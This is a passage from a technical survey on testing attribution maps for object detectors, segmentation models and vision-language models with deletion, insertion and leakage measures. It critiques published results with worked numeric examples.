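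D-Deletion also can't show which pixels determine where a box's edges fall, because if $\gamma$ is 0.5, the box can shrink to little more than half its size without lowering the score. The D-RISE score, by contrast, falls with any loss of overlap.

### Class and position as separate targets

A score tied to one object still mixes the evidence for its class with the evidence for its position. *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports three areas under the curve for each test. One uses the product of confidence and box overlap, and the other two use the confidence alone and the overlap alone of the box with the highest product.

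Their results cover D-RISE and ODAM, a gradient method designed to explain individual detections. The table lists the area under the insertion curve on COCO for two conventional detectors.

| Detector | Method | Confidence | Overlap | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | D-RISE | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.752 |
| YOLOv3 | ODAM | 0.894 | 0.794 | 0.733 |
| FCOS | D-RISE | 0.497 | 0.858 | 0.442 |
| FCOS | ODAM | 0.474 | 0.871 | 0.427 |

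On YOLOv3, ODAM is better at showing what supports the class, and D-RISE is better at showing what supports the position. On FCOS, the reverse is true. D-RISE leads on the product for both detectors, so the product alone doesn't reveal this difference. The gaps are at most 0.03, and another sample of images might reverse some of them, but this is the kind of disagreement we would expect from the three-region dog example.

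Overlap can be misleading when reported alone. On Grounding DINO, which detects objects named in a text prompt, the best method had a deletion area of 0.088 for confidence and 0.330 for overlap. The detector proposes many boxes even for a badly degraded image, and one of them usually overlaps the target somewhat, with confidence close to zero. An overlap area of 0.330 therefore doesn't mean that the detector still found the object a third of the time.

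Florence-2 writes box coordinates as text and gives no confidence score, so Chen and colleagues could measure only box overlap. D-RISE reached an insertion area of 0.748 and a deletion area of 0.097 on COCO, but these figures aren't comparable with those for other detectors, whose scores multiply overlap by confidence.

### Searching for the best regions

Chen and colleagues' own method, Visual Precision Search (VPS), divides the image into about 100 regions of similar colour and ranks them by a greedy search. If $g(S)$ is the product score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, and $V$ is the set of all regions, each step adds the region that most increases

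$$F(S) = g(S) + 1 - g(V\setminus S)$$

The first term rewards regions that are enough for the detection when shown alone, which insertion tests measure. The second rewards regions whose removal destroys the detection, which deletion tests measure. On Grounding DINO, Chen and colleagues got areas of 0.537 for insertion and 0.080 for deletion when they searched with the first term alone, 0.363 and 0.038 with the second alone, and 0.546 and 0.038 with the full score. Each term mostly improves the test it resembles, so VPS's lead over D-RISE (0.441 and 0.040) comes partly from optimising what the tests measure, as with the other searches that do this directly.

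The search also takes many runs of the detector. Ranking $m$ regions requires $m(m+1)/2$ comparisons, or 5,050 for 100 regions, and each comparison needs one run with the regions visible and one with them removed. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search meant to need fewer runs. PhaseWin scores all the remaining regions once, keeps the best, discards those that add much less, and searches closely among the promising ones before scoring the remaining regions again. The table gives results on COCO with Grounding DINO.

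| Method | Runs of the detector | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.441 | 0.040 |
| VPS, 50 regions | 2,549 | 0.520 | 0.038 |
| VPS, 100 regions | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.038 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 |
| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 |

Gu and colleagues claim that PhaseWin achieves over 95% of the greedy search's quality with about 20% of the computation. In their table, PhaseWin with 100 regions reaches 94% of the greedy search's insertion area with 28% of the runs. A developer could do better by using the greedy search with 50 regions, which takes fewer runs than PhaseWin with 100 and scores better on both the deletion and insertion tests. PhaseWin is more convincing when runs are limited, since it gets a better insertion area from 537 runs than D-RISE gets from 5,000.

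However, D-RISE's 5,000 runs cover every detection in the image, while a search has to start again for each one. In a street scene with 20 detections, VPS with 100 regions would need 202,000 runs and PhaseWin with 50 regions about 10,700. D-RISE also did better with more masks in Andres and colleagues' battery images, where its D-Deletion area fell from 0.078 with 500 masks to 0.034 with 10,000.

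The searches are more clearly useful on failed detections, where the question is what would have let the detector succeed. Chen and colleagues took objects that Grounding DINO had misclassified, set the correct box and class as the target, and revealed regions in the order each map ranked them. They counted a success if the detector found the object correctly at any point. On COCO, the detector succeeded on 70% of the misclassified objects with VPS and 50% with D-RISE. For objects the detector had missed altogether, the figures were 41% and 27%.

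A success proves that hiding part of the image can correct the error, but not that the hidden part contained a distracting object, since the black areas also alter the image. VPS also tries thousands of combinations in search of a high score on the correct answer, so it may find some that work by luck. An equally long search over random combinations would show how often that happens.

### Regions that matter together

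Some regions help a detector only in combination. For example, a detection might score 0.7 with patches A and B together but 0.1 with either alone, while patch C alone gives 0.3. A method that scores patches one at a time ranks C first and may underrate A and B. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) addresses this with VX-CODE, a greedy search that can add or remove several patches at a time.

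They tested it on 1,000 confident COCO detections by DETR, a transformer-based detector. Choosing one patch at a time gave an insertion area of 0.904 and a deletion area of 0.053, and choosing three at a time gave 0.909 and 0.052. D-RISE scored 0.839 and 0.149. Almost all of the lead over D-RISE therefore comes from the search and very little from considering patches in groups, although even the single-patch search takes account of the patches already chosen. Groups helped more on misclassified objects, where the insertion area rose from 0.707 to 0.738.

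The comparison gives VX-CODE an advantage because it uses a different map for each test. It builds the insertion map by adding patches and the deletion map by removing them, while the other methods use a single map for both tests. The two VX-CODE maps can also differ. For one surfboard, the insertion map included the sea around the board and the deletion map showed only the board. Both may be right, because the sea can help the detector recognise a partly visible board without being necessary when the whole board is visible. But a user who sees only one map could draw the wrong conclusion about how the detector uses context.

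VX-CODE is also slow. On one GPU, choosing patches in pairs took 768 seconds per detection, or 96 seconds with two shortcuts that barely changed the results.

Yamauchi and colleagues also ran VPS on Grounding DINO and report areas of 0.946 for insertion and 0.300 for deletion. Chen and colleagues had reported 0.546 and 0.038 for the same method and detector. The choice of score probably explains much of the difference. Yamauchi and colleagues multiply the overlap by the cosine similarity and leave out objectness. Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the probabilities. If "dog" falls from 0.6 to 0.06 and "cat" from 0.3 to 0.03, the similarity doesn't change, so the score can stay high even when the detector's confidence is close to zero. They also selected detections with a class score above 0.6, which also affects the area.

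### How detection strength changes the area

Let $f_0$ be the score of a detection before any pixels are removed, and let $r(t)$ be the share of that score that remains when a fraction $t$ of the pixels is gone. The deletion area is then

$$A = f_0\int_0^1 r(t)\,dt$$

Suppose removing the pixels in three equal steps lowers a detection's score, as a fraction of its original value, from 1 to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0. The area under this relative curve is (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.417. A detection that starts at 0.8 gets a deletion area of 0.333, and one that starts at 0.4 gets 0.167. The second map's lower area makes it appear twice as good, although both maps are equally good at finding what the detector relied on.

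Insertion areas have the opposite bias, because a weak detection's score can't rise very high. Results from Chen and colleagues fit this pattern. D-RISE's insertion and deletion areas on four conventional detectors were 0.752 and 0.189 for YOLOv3, 0.676 and 0.081 for Mask R-CNN, 0.488 and 0.062 for SSD, and 0.442 and 0.057 for FCOS. The detectors' ranking on insertion was the reverse of their ranking on deletion, where lower is better. If the areas measured only the quality of the maps, the two rankings should tend to agree. Differences in the detectors' typical confidence would produce this reversal, although four detectors are too few to prove that they did.

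### An audit of pedestrian detection

Florez-Zela (2026) measured the effect directly in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*. He used YOLOv8s, trained on COCO, and video frames from two datasets recorded from moving vehicles, PIE and JAAD. From each dataset he took 300 pedestrians that the detector had found, 100 each from the lowest, middle and highest third by confidence. He fixed these groups before computing any attribution maps, and kept detections with a confidence as low as 0.001 to include weak ones.

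For each pedestrian, he cropped the image to about three times the width and height of the box, built five D-RISE maps from 2,000 masks each, and averaged their deletion areas. The maps alone took six million detector runs. The score was box overlap times confidence, and he replaced removed pixels with black. The last column of the table shows the average area divided by the average initial strength.

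| Dataset and confidence group | Initial strength | Deletion area | Area / strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

The smaller deletion areas for weak detections don't necessarily mean that the explanations are more faithful there. This matters to carmakers because weak detections are the dangerous ones. The deletion area tends to rise with initial strength, with a rank correlation of 0.82 on JAAD, 0.70 on PIE and 0.76 overall. Dividing the area by initial strength removes most of the rise from the low to the high group. In JAAD, for example, the high group's area was about four times the low group's before the division and 1.3 times after it.

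Florez-Zela also found the correlation with EigenCAM, which takes the main pattern of variation in one layer of the network and needs only one run. EigenCAM's average area was much worse than D-RISE's, at 0.350 against 0.112, but its correlation with initial strength was 0.74.

To compare PIE and JAAD fairly, Florez-Zela sorted the pedestrians into five bins by initial strength and compared the datasets within each bin. D-RISE's area was larger on PIE by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048 in the three middle bins, which cover strengths from 0.2 to 0.8. All three gaps remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In these bins, a randomly chosen PIE pedestrian would have a larger area than a randomly chosen JAAD pedestrian about 70% of the time. Average initial strength still differed between the datasets by up to 0.013 within these bins, far too little to explain the gaps. The gaps in the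 two outer bins were small and not significant.

Florez-Zela concludes that the faithfulness of the explanations depends on the dataset. The gap between datasets looks real, but the maps may not be the cause, because a deletion area also depends on how much of an object can be removed before the detector's score falls. If pedestrians in PIE are easier to recognise from a few remaining parts, their scores will fall more slowly even when the map is perfect. Removing pixels in random order would help separate the two explanations, because a similar gap under random removal would suggest that the images are the cause. The EigenCAM results hint at this, with gaps of 0.040 and 0.061 in two of the middle bins, about as large as D-RISE's, but these gaps varied too much between pedestrians to be significant.

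Florez-Zela gives the largest fraction of pixels removed as 0.5 in the text but 0.3 in the list of settings. He divides the area under each curve by the range of removal, so a curve that reaches zero before 0.3 would have an area two-thirds larger with a limit of 0.3 than with 0.5. The comparison between datasets should hold if he used one limit throughout, but nobody can reproduce the absolute areas without knowing which limit he used.

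### Normalising and matching

The obvious correction is to divide each curve by its starting value. Both detections in the example above then score 0.417. Sakib and colleagues did this for segmentation, and the gaps between PIE and JAAD remained in the three middle bins.

Normalising can change which method scores better. Suppose method A has relative areas of 0.3 on a strong detection ($f_0$ = 0.9) and 0.7 on a weak one ($f_0$ = 0.2), while method B has 0.4 on both. A looks better on average raw area, where lower is better, with 0.205 against 0.220 for B. B looks better on average relative area, with 0.4 against 0.5 for A. Raw areas give strong detections more weight in the average, which is probably not what a developer wants if they care about pedestrians the detector nearly missed.

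Normalising magnifies noise. If a detection starts at 0.05, a random change of 0.02 is 40% of its starting score. Florez-Zela found the normalised areas unstable in the lowest bin for this reason, and used them only as a secondary check.

Matching by initial strength avoids dividing by small numbers, but it needs many detections. His lowest bin had only 30 pedestrians from PIE, and his middle bins had between 40 and 122 from each dataset. Matching also controls only for strength, so the pedestrians in a bin can still differ in size, lighting or how much of the body is hidden. The two corrections have different weaknesses, so they work well together.

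Comparisons should match pedestrians on detection strength at the start of the deletion test. Florez-Zela sorted pedestrians into thirds by detection confidence in the full frame but ran the test on crops, where the detector's response can differ. In the lowest third, full-frame confidence had almost no correlation with the deletion area, while initial strength in the crop correlated with it at 0.80 on JAAD and 0.73 on PIE.

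### Checks for a detector explanation

A deletion test on a detector should track one box and report its confidence and overlap separately, as well as their product. It should also keep low-confidence boxes, because with a cut-off at 0.7, a fall in confidence from 0.71 to 0.69 counts as a complete loss. Chen and colleagues found that discarding boxes below 0.35 when building VPS maps for Grounding DINO lowered the area under the insertion curve from 0.546 to 0.486 and raised the area under the deletion curve from 0.038 to 0.064.

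Tests on object detectors should include one more baseline besides random order, which is removing pixels from the centre of the predicted box outwards. This order will destroy most detections quickly, and the user already has the box, so a map that can't beat it adds little to what the box shows. None of the comparisons above includes this baseline, so it isn't known how much of D-RISE's or VPS's success comes from finding the object.

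The replacement value also needs checking, because most of these results come from blacking out pixels, which can badly distort a test, as Poolpol and colleagues showed with breast scans. Repeating the tests with blurred pixels would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement value.

Cropping keeps the test from using most of its steps on distant background, but it also removes any context outside the crop. To find out whether context matters, the developer has to run the test on the full image. A claim about a particular object, such as the tap above the sink, should be tested separately. The developer covers only the tap in many images, then covers only an equally large patch at the same distance from the sink, and compares how far the score falls.

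## Deletion and leakage tests on segmentation models

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so its output already outlines the objects it found. A heatmap that highlights a cow seems to add nothing to an outline of the cow. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) suggest that this is one reason attribution research has neglected segmentation, in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*.

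The outline a segmentation model draws around an object doesn't show why the model chose the label. In an example from *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues, 2019), a network labelled a cow on a road as a horse. When the researchers removed everything except the cow, the network labelled it correctly, so the surroundings had contributed to the error.

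### Choosing the pixels to explain

The network makes a separate decision at every pixel, so the user first has to choose which pixels to explain. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, introduced Seg-Grad-CAM, which replaces Grad-CAM's class score with the sum of the class's logits over a set of pixels $M$:

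$$y^c = \sum_{(i,j)\in M} y^c_{ij}$$

$M$ can be a single pixel, one object or the whole image. The rest of the method is ordinary Grad-CAM, so $M$ affects only each filter's weight, and the filter's grid still covers the whole image.

The map can therefore credit an object that had no effect on the score, a weakness that Klotz and colleagues pointed out with two aeroplanes. If a photograph shows two similar birds and $M$ covers only the one on the right, both get the same credit, even if the left one had no effect. Vinogradova and colleagues point out that a map can even extend beyond the receptive field, the part of the image that can influence the chosen pixels.

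Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023), in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, keep the gradients local:

$$L = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \mathrm{Up}\Big[\mathrm{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big]\odot A^k\Big)$$

Pool takes the mean or maximum of the gradient in small windows, and Up resizes the result to the grid. With 1 by 1 windows, each location keeps its own gradient, so a left-hand bird that had no effect gets no attribution. With mean pooling and one window covering the whole grid, the method reduces to Seg-Grad-CAM. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (2024) combines the same two ideas under the name Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM and applies the method to medical scans and street scenes.

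The evidence for both methods consists mostly of example pictures. Vinogradova and colleagues report no quantitative test. Hasany and colleagues judged by eye that their maps agreed better with RISE than Seg-Grad-CAM's did. They also treated localised maps as more credible, reasoning that one corner of an image is unlikely to affect the label in the opposite corner.

The choice of layer also matters more in a segmentation model than in a classifier. A U-Net, a common design in medical imaging, shrinks the image to a coarse grid called the bottleneck and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail past the bottleneck. In *MiSuRe*, Hasany and colleagues note that the bottleneck summarises the image but doesn't determine the output alone, while the last layer determines the output but no longer summarises the image. Vinogradova and colleagues found that maps looked more like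 the output mask as the chosen layer moved from the bottleneck towards the last layer. *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations* (2025) reports that maps from the final layers of a U-Net were uninformative.

*Improved Segmentation of Polyps and Visual Explainability Analysis* (2025) computes its attribution map from the final decoder layer, with the sum of the logits over the predicted polyp as the target score. It claims that this ensures the map highlights regions that contributed to the segmentation and not background artefacts. But a map from that layer may largely repeat the predicted outline, so a highlight confined to the polyp is weak evidence that the network ignored the background.

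### How far segmentation depends on context

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, measured the effect of context without attribution maps. They removed one object at a time from photographs, filled the gap using a network trained to generate plausible backgrounds, and checked whether the model's labels for the rest of the image became more or less accurate. With the segmentation network UperNet, removing cars changed the IoU for roads by more than a set threshold in 21% of cases, and for sidewalks in 22%. Some of the changes were far from the removed object.

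The painted-in areas might have caused some of the changes. Shetty and colleagues argue that artefacts should affect all classes, whereas only particular pairs of classes were sensitive. Results on unedited photographs support their argument. The IoU for sidewalks was 0.67 in images with cars and 0.40 in images without them. Streets without cars may be harder to label for other reasons, but when the researchers retrained the network on images with objects removed, the IoU rose to 0.46 in images without cars and barely changed in images with them (0.65).

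Hoyer and colleagues developed a method, grid saliency, that searches for the context a prediction needs. It keeps the object visible, removes everything else, and finds the smallest area $m$ of the surroundings that restores the network's confidence in the object's region $R$:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m\; \lambda\|m\|_1 + \frac{\|R \odot \max(f_c(x) - f_c(x_m),\,0)\|_1}{\|R\|_1}$$

Here $x_m$ is the image with only the object and the area $m$ visible, and $f_c$ gives the network's output for class $c$ at each pixel. The first term penalises a large area and the second penalises lost confidence. If the object alone is enough to preserve the network's confidence, the map is empty.

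Hoyer and colleagues tested grid saliency on images where they knew which half of the background should influence the network. Each image had a handwritten digit on two background textures, one in the upper half and one in the lower. In the biased training sets, one texture always accompanied a particular digit. The trained networks segmented that digit worse when the textures were random, so they had learned to rely on the texture. Grid saliency put over 90% of its context attribution in the half with that texture. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients put about 50% there, no better than chance, even though the researchers smoothed those maps to the same resolution. The test is easy in one respect, because a method only has to place the cue in one of two halves.

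On street scenes, 22% of the context attribution for correctly labelled cyclists fell on bicycles, compared with 10% for cyclists mislabelled as pedestrians. The network may use the bicycle to recognise the cyclist, but the difference could also arise if bicycles were hidden more often in the mislabelled cases, leaving less of them to highlight.

An accurate heatmap shows where the feature that mattered is, but not what it is. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (2023) therefore adds concept-based explanations, which describe both.

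### A benchmark for region maps

In March 2026, Sakib and colleagues published a benchmark that tests maps inside and outside the region separately. Its score $s$ is the average probability of the class over the annotated region $M$. The tester replaces the highest-ranked 20% of the pixels inside $M$ with the mean colour and records the new score, $s_{\text{in}}$. Starting again from the original image, the tester does the same to the highest-ranked 20% outside $M$ and records $s_{\text{out}}$. Leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero, the measures are

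$$\text{TDD} = \frac{s - s_{\text{in}}}{s}, \qquad \text{ODD} = \frac{s - s_{\text{out}}}{s}, \qquad \text{leakage} = \frac{|\text{ODD}|}{|\text{TDD}|}$$

A higher target deletion drop (TDD) is better, while the benchmark treats an off-target deletion drop (ODD) close to zero as better. Suppose the score falls from 0.9 to 0.6 after deletion inside the region and from 0.9 to 0.72 after deletion outside it. TDD is then 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.333, ODD is 0.18 / 0.9 = 0.2, and the leakage ratio is 0.6.

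TDD ranks only pixels inside the region, so a map that merely copies the object's outline gets no credit. But the benchmark doesn't include a random ordering for comparison, so it isn't clear how large a drop deleting a random 20% of the region would cause.

Sakib and colleagues used Pascal VOC and SBD, which supplies further outlines for Pascal VOC images, and three pretrained networks: DeepLabV3 and FCN, which both use ResNet50 to extract features, and LRASPP, which uses MobileNetV3. They compared Seg-Grad-CAM, Seg-XRes-CAM, occlusion on a 14 by 14 grid, and their own method, DEA. DEA combines the Seg-XRes-CAM map $A_g$ with the occlusion map $A_r$, both scaled from 0 to 1:

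$$A = 0.65\,A_g(1 + 0.35\,A_r) + 0.35\,A_r$$

A location that scores high only on the gradient map gets 0.65, one that scores high only on occlusion gets 0.35, and one that scores high on both gets 1.23.

Occlusion had the largest target deletion drop. Seg-XRes-CAM was the fastest method and the most stable, meaning that its maps changed least when the researchers flipped the image or slightly altered its noise, blur, brightness or contrast. DEA fell between the two. It beat Seg-XRes-CAM on target deletion in all 17 runs, but it includes a map built from the score the test uses, so some improvement was to be expected. Stability also doesn't prove that a map is accurate, because a map that always traced the object's outline would be very stable.

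The insertion test starts from an image of uniform mean colour and restores the same 20% of the region. The table shows the average gain in the score.

| Method | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.281 | 0.123 |
| Seg-XRes-CAM | 0.226 | 0.060 |
| DEA | 0.114 | 0.074 |
| Occlusion | 0.097 | 0.031 |

Occlusion ranks first on deletion but last on insertion. Sakib and colleagues explain that insertion favours broader maps. Every method restores the same share of pixels, so broader maps can't gain by restoring more of them. The likelier reason is that Seg-Grad-CAM's smooth maps select a compact patch, which a network can recognise more easily than scattered cells. The choice of method would therefore depend on whether a user wants to know which parts of the image the network needs or which parts are enough.

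### What the leakage ratio measures

Sakib and colleagues describe the leakage ratio as a measure of attribution that falls outside the target. However, the ratio penalises accurate maps when the network uses context.

Suppose the region in the worked example is a sidewalk, and the network relies partly on a parked car to recognise it. An accurate map ranks the car highest among the outside pixels. Removing the car lowers the score to 0.72, which gives a leakage ratio of 0.6. A second map is identical inside the region but wrongly ranks a patch of sky highest outside it. Removing the sky lowers the score only to 0.89, so the ratio is 0.03. The second map therefore does far better on the leakage test, although it missed the car. The digits with a planted texture would cause the same problem, because the correct context map lies entirely outside the digit.

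The ratio also does not measure how much attribution lies outside the region. It uses the ranking of the outside pixels but not their values, so dividing all those values by 100 would leave the ratio unchanged. The two deletions can also differ greatly in size. If an object covers 10% of a 224 by 224 image, the test removes about 1,000 pixels inside the region and about 9,000 outside.

Absolute ODD also counts a rise in the score as leakage. For Seg-XRes-CAM on Pascal VOC, it averaged about 2.565 on DeepLabV3, against 0.265 on FCN and 0.116 on LRASPP. The outlier appeared with both random seeds, and Sakib and colleagues attribute it to the way DeepLabV3 concentrates attribution. But ODD can't exceed 1 when the score falls, because a probability can't drop below zero. By the published formula, an average of 2.565 means that removing background raised the score on some images, and to at least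 3.5 times its starting value on at least one. The starting score on that image must have been below 0.29, so the network had barely recognised the object.

The same effect may explain why occlusion had the lowest off-target figure, even though it ranks background cells by how much covering them lowers the score, and its top cells should therefore cause the largest drops. Occlusion gives a low rank to cells whose removal raises the score, which may keep its figure low.

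The off-target deletion would be more useful as a test of whether a map highlights the context a network uses. The tester should keep the sign of the change and compare it with the change from removing random background patches of the same size. Attribution outside the region is an error if removing those pixels has no more effect than removing the random patches. If the effect is larger, those pixels are probably context the network uses.

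The benchmark has other limitations. It tests only the most frequent class in each image, which favours large objects, and shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Its occlusion cells are 16 pixels wide, so they cannot separate thin structures such as poles from their surroundings. Sakib and colleagues report the spread between runs but no significance tests.

### Regions that are sufficient on their own

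Hasany and colleagues' method, MiSuRe, accounts for the context around an object. It cuts out the predicted object, places it on a black background and runs the network again. It then compares the new outline with the original using the Dice score, which is twice the area the two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. If the score is 0.9 or less, MiSuRe expands the visible area and repeats the test. The number of expansions gives a rough measure of how much nearby context the network needs. Once the score exceeds 0.9, an optimisation step removes parts of the visible area that the network doesn't need. The method works with any network, and Hasany and colleagues apply it to abdominal CT scans as well as photographs.

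In the first step, cutting along the predicted outline creates a sharp edge where the network should draw its boundary, so the network might trace the edge without recognising the object. One control would be to fill the same shape with unrelated texture and see whether the network still outlines it.

### Few-shot segmentation

A few-shot segmentation model learns a new class from one or a few support images, in which the object is outlined, and then segments the object in a new image, the query. The user may want to know which parts of the support images mattered. In *Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design*, De Marinis, Kaymak and colleagues (2025) therefore remove pixels only from the support images, so that the query stays intact for the model to segment.

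The main measure is the accuracy lost when the model is given only the top-ranked fraction $p$ of the support pixels. If the mean IoU is 60% with complete support images and 43% with the top 1% of their pixels, the loss is 17 points. Measuring this loss takes two runs of the model, compared with 75 for a full curve.

AffEx uses the similarity scores that many of these models already compute between the query and the support images. For each query location, it converts the scores into shares that add up to 1 over all support locations. It then averages these shares over the region to be explained, adjusts for support pixels that match everything in the query, and makes the scores outside the support outline negative.

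The table gives the loss at 1% on COCO with one support image. The second row is a baseline that ignores the model and returns the support outline with a little random noise.

| Map | DCAMA | INSID3 | GF-SAM | Matcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 33.8 | 59.1 | 46.8 | 46.2 |
| Noisy outline | 27.1 | 36.6 | 15.5 | 28.8 |
| LIME | 26.4 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 40.5 |
| AffEx | 17.2 | 23.8 | 29.6 | 35.5 |

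On DCAMA, in the setting shown, the noisy outline did better than five of the seven existing methods at 1% and all seven at 5%. AffEx also uses the outline, but a version without it still lost only 19.8 points on DCAMA, so the similarity scores contribute useful information. AffEx's advantage is less consistent over the full curves. On insertion area minus deletion area, it ranked first in five of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and the noisy outline ranked first in the other three.

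GF-SAM and Matcher use the similarity scores only to place points on the query, which they pass to Segment Anything (SAM), a model that outlines whatever object a user indicates. De Marinis and colleagues interpret AffEx's weaker results on these two models as a sign that SAM mostly determines the output, not as a fault in the map. Any bad result could be explained away like this, so the interpretation needs separate evidence. When they weakened the strongest half of the similarities inside the outline, GF-SAM and Matcher lost 31% and 24% of their accuracy, compared with 58% for DCAMA and 83% for INSID3. But when they weakened only the strongest 1%, DCAMA, GF-SAM and Matcher each lost less than 3%, so the evidence supports their interpretation only for large changes.

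All these tests replace removed pixels with zeros, and none involves several classes competing for the same query.

### Models that segment on request

Users normally prompt SAM with points or boxes, and its latest version, SAM 3, also accepts text. An attribution map for such a model explains its response to one image and one prompt. According to *Prompt Engineering in Segment Anything Model* (2025), moving a point slightly can change the mask drastically, and researchers have done little systematic work on how prompts lead to masks. A tester should therefore move the point by a few pixels and compute the map again. If the map differs, the tester should check whether the mask also changed before blaming the attribution method.

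When a segmentation model takes a text prompt, a high region score doesn't show that the model understood the prompt. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) introduces 2,146 test cases in which the object's shape and position stay the same but its surface, material or surroundings suggest something else. Each case pairs a correct prompt with a misleading one, and models often drew an accurate mask for both. The tester could look for the evidence for the concept by explaining the score for the correct prompt minus the score for the misleading one.

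*Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (2026) instead replaces the object with a similar-looking one of another kind and leaves the rest of the scene unchanged. If the model still outlines the replacement under the original object's name, the original object can't have been the evidence. These image pairs test the model, not an attribution method, but they could be used to check an attribution map that credits only the object.

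### Checks for a segmentation map

Anyone who reports an attribution map for a segmentation model should name the layer and say whether $M$ is the predicted region or the annotated one. The predicted region is better for studying what the model did, while the annotated region is better for studying an object it missed. Cases with a low starting score should be reported separately, because a few of them may have produced the DeepLabV3 outlier.

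Deletion tests inside the region should use random removal as the baseline, and tests over the whole image should use a noisy copy of the outline. If a map suggests that the network relies on a particular nearby object, the tester can paint out that object, as Shetty and colleagues did, and then an equally large patch of background as a control.

The region also has to fit what the user wants to explain. A surgeon may care most about the edge of a tumour, but an average over the whole tumour changes little when only the predictions at the edge change. In a square region 100 pixels wide, a band 2 pixels deep along the edge contains 784 of the 10,000 pixels. If the probability in that band falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and the rest doesn't change, the region's average falls by less than 0.05. To explain the edge, the user should use the band as $M$.

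## Tests on models that combine images and text

A vision-language model asked the colour of a banana in a black-and-white photograph may well answer "yellow", because it has learned from text that bananas are usually yellow. Researchers call such learned associations language priors. The model may also base a word on the prompt or on words it has already written. A deletion test on the image therefore has to separate the words that depend on the image from those the model would have written anyway.

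### Fixed-prefix scoring

A vision-language model gives each token of its answer a probability that depends on the image, the prompt and the earlier tokens. In fixed-prefix scoring, the tester saves the model's answer for the intact image, then removes part of the image and runs the model again with the same prompt and the saved answer. This run gives a new probability for each saved token, given the original tokens before it. The tester combines the probabilities of the chosen tokens into one score, and repeats the run and the scoring after removing more of the image.

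How the tester combines the word probabilities can change which image region looks most important. Suppose a ten-word caption has nine words that are easy to predict from the rest of the sentence and one, "dog", that needs the image. Removing the dog from the image lowers the probability of each predictable word from 0.95 to 0.85 and that of "dog" from 0.8 to 0.2. Removing a patch of background lowers each predictable word's probability from 0.95 to 0.75 and leaves "dog" at 0.8. The last column uses natural logarithms, so its values are in nats.

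| Region removed | Fall for "dog" alone | Fall in mean probability | Fall in mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.24 nats |
| Background | 0 | 0.18 | 0.21 nats |

The mean probability ranks the background first, although removing it has no effect on the only word that needs the image. The mean log-probability ranks the dog first because it measures relative changes. "Dog" falls by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 nats and each predictable word by only 0.11, but the average of 0.24 still hides most of the fall for "dog". Logarithms can also give too much weight to words that were unlikely from the start, since a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts for 4.6 nats.

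The problem gets worse as answers get longer. *Tracing the Evidence* scores a model's whole written reasoning, which can run to 2,048 tokens, by the exponential of the mean log-probability. If the probabilities of 10 tokens in a 200-token response fall from 0.8 to 0.2 and the rest don't change, the score falls by only 7%. The paper rescales each curve to run from 1 to 0, so a 7% fall would fill the whole range. This makes responses comparable, but it magnifies noise and hides how little of the text depended on the image.

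### Words that need the image

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, measured how much the choice of words to explain matters. (MLLMs are multimodal large language models, including vision-language models that write text.) Their method, EAGLE, explains the summed probability of tokens chosen by the user, which can be one word, a phrase or the whole answer. It uses the greedy search from VPS, which some of the same researchers developed for detectors. EAGLE divides the image into 64 regions and favours those that make the chosen tokens likely when only those regions are shown, and unlikely when they are removed.

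The tests of EAGLE used captions for COCO photographs and answers to MMVP, a set of questions about visual details. Insertion and deletion areas were computed for all tokens and then for only the "sensitive" tokens, whose score changes by more than 0.2 when the whole image is masked. The table gives these areas for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ are existing methods that use gradients.

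| Text and tokens scored | LLaVA-CAM | IGOS++ | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, all | 0.561 / 0.546 | 0.560 / 0.507 | 0.701 / 0.460 |
| Captions, sensitive | 0.447 / 0.421 | 0.440 / 0.362 | 0.634 / 0.299 |
| Answers, all | 0.751 / 0.749 | 0.739 / 0.721 | 0.782 / 0.700 |
| Answers, sensitive | 0.497 / 0.485 | 0.451 / 0.385 | 0.590 / 0.368 |

When all tokens are scored, EAGLE's insertion area is 25% above the best rival's on captions but only 4% above it on answers. When only sensitive tokens are scored, the leads are 42% and 19%. Chen and colleagues say the leads are smaller on answers because the model relies more on reasoning and language priors. The deletion areas fit this explanation, since answer tokens still average a probability of about 0.70 over the test when the image is deleted in EAGLE's order. Answers also tend to repeat the question. If a user asks whether a dog is facing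 left or right and the model replies "The dog is facing left", only the word "left" depends on the image.

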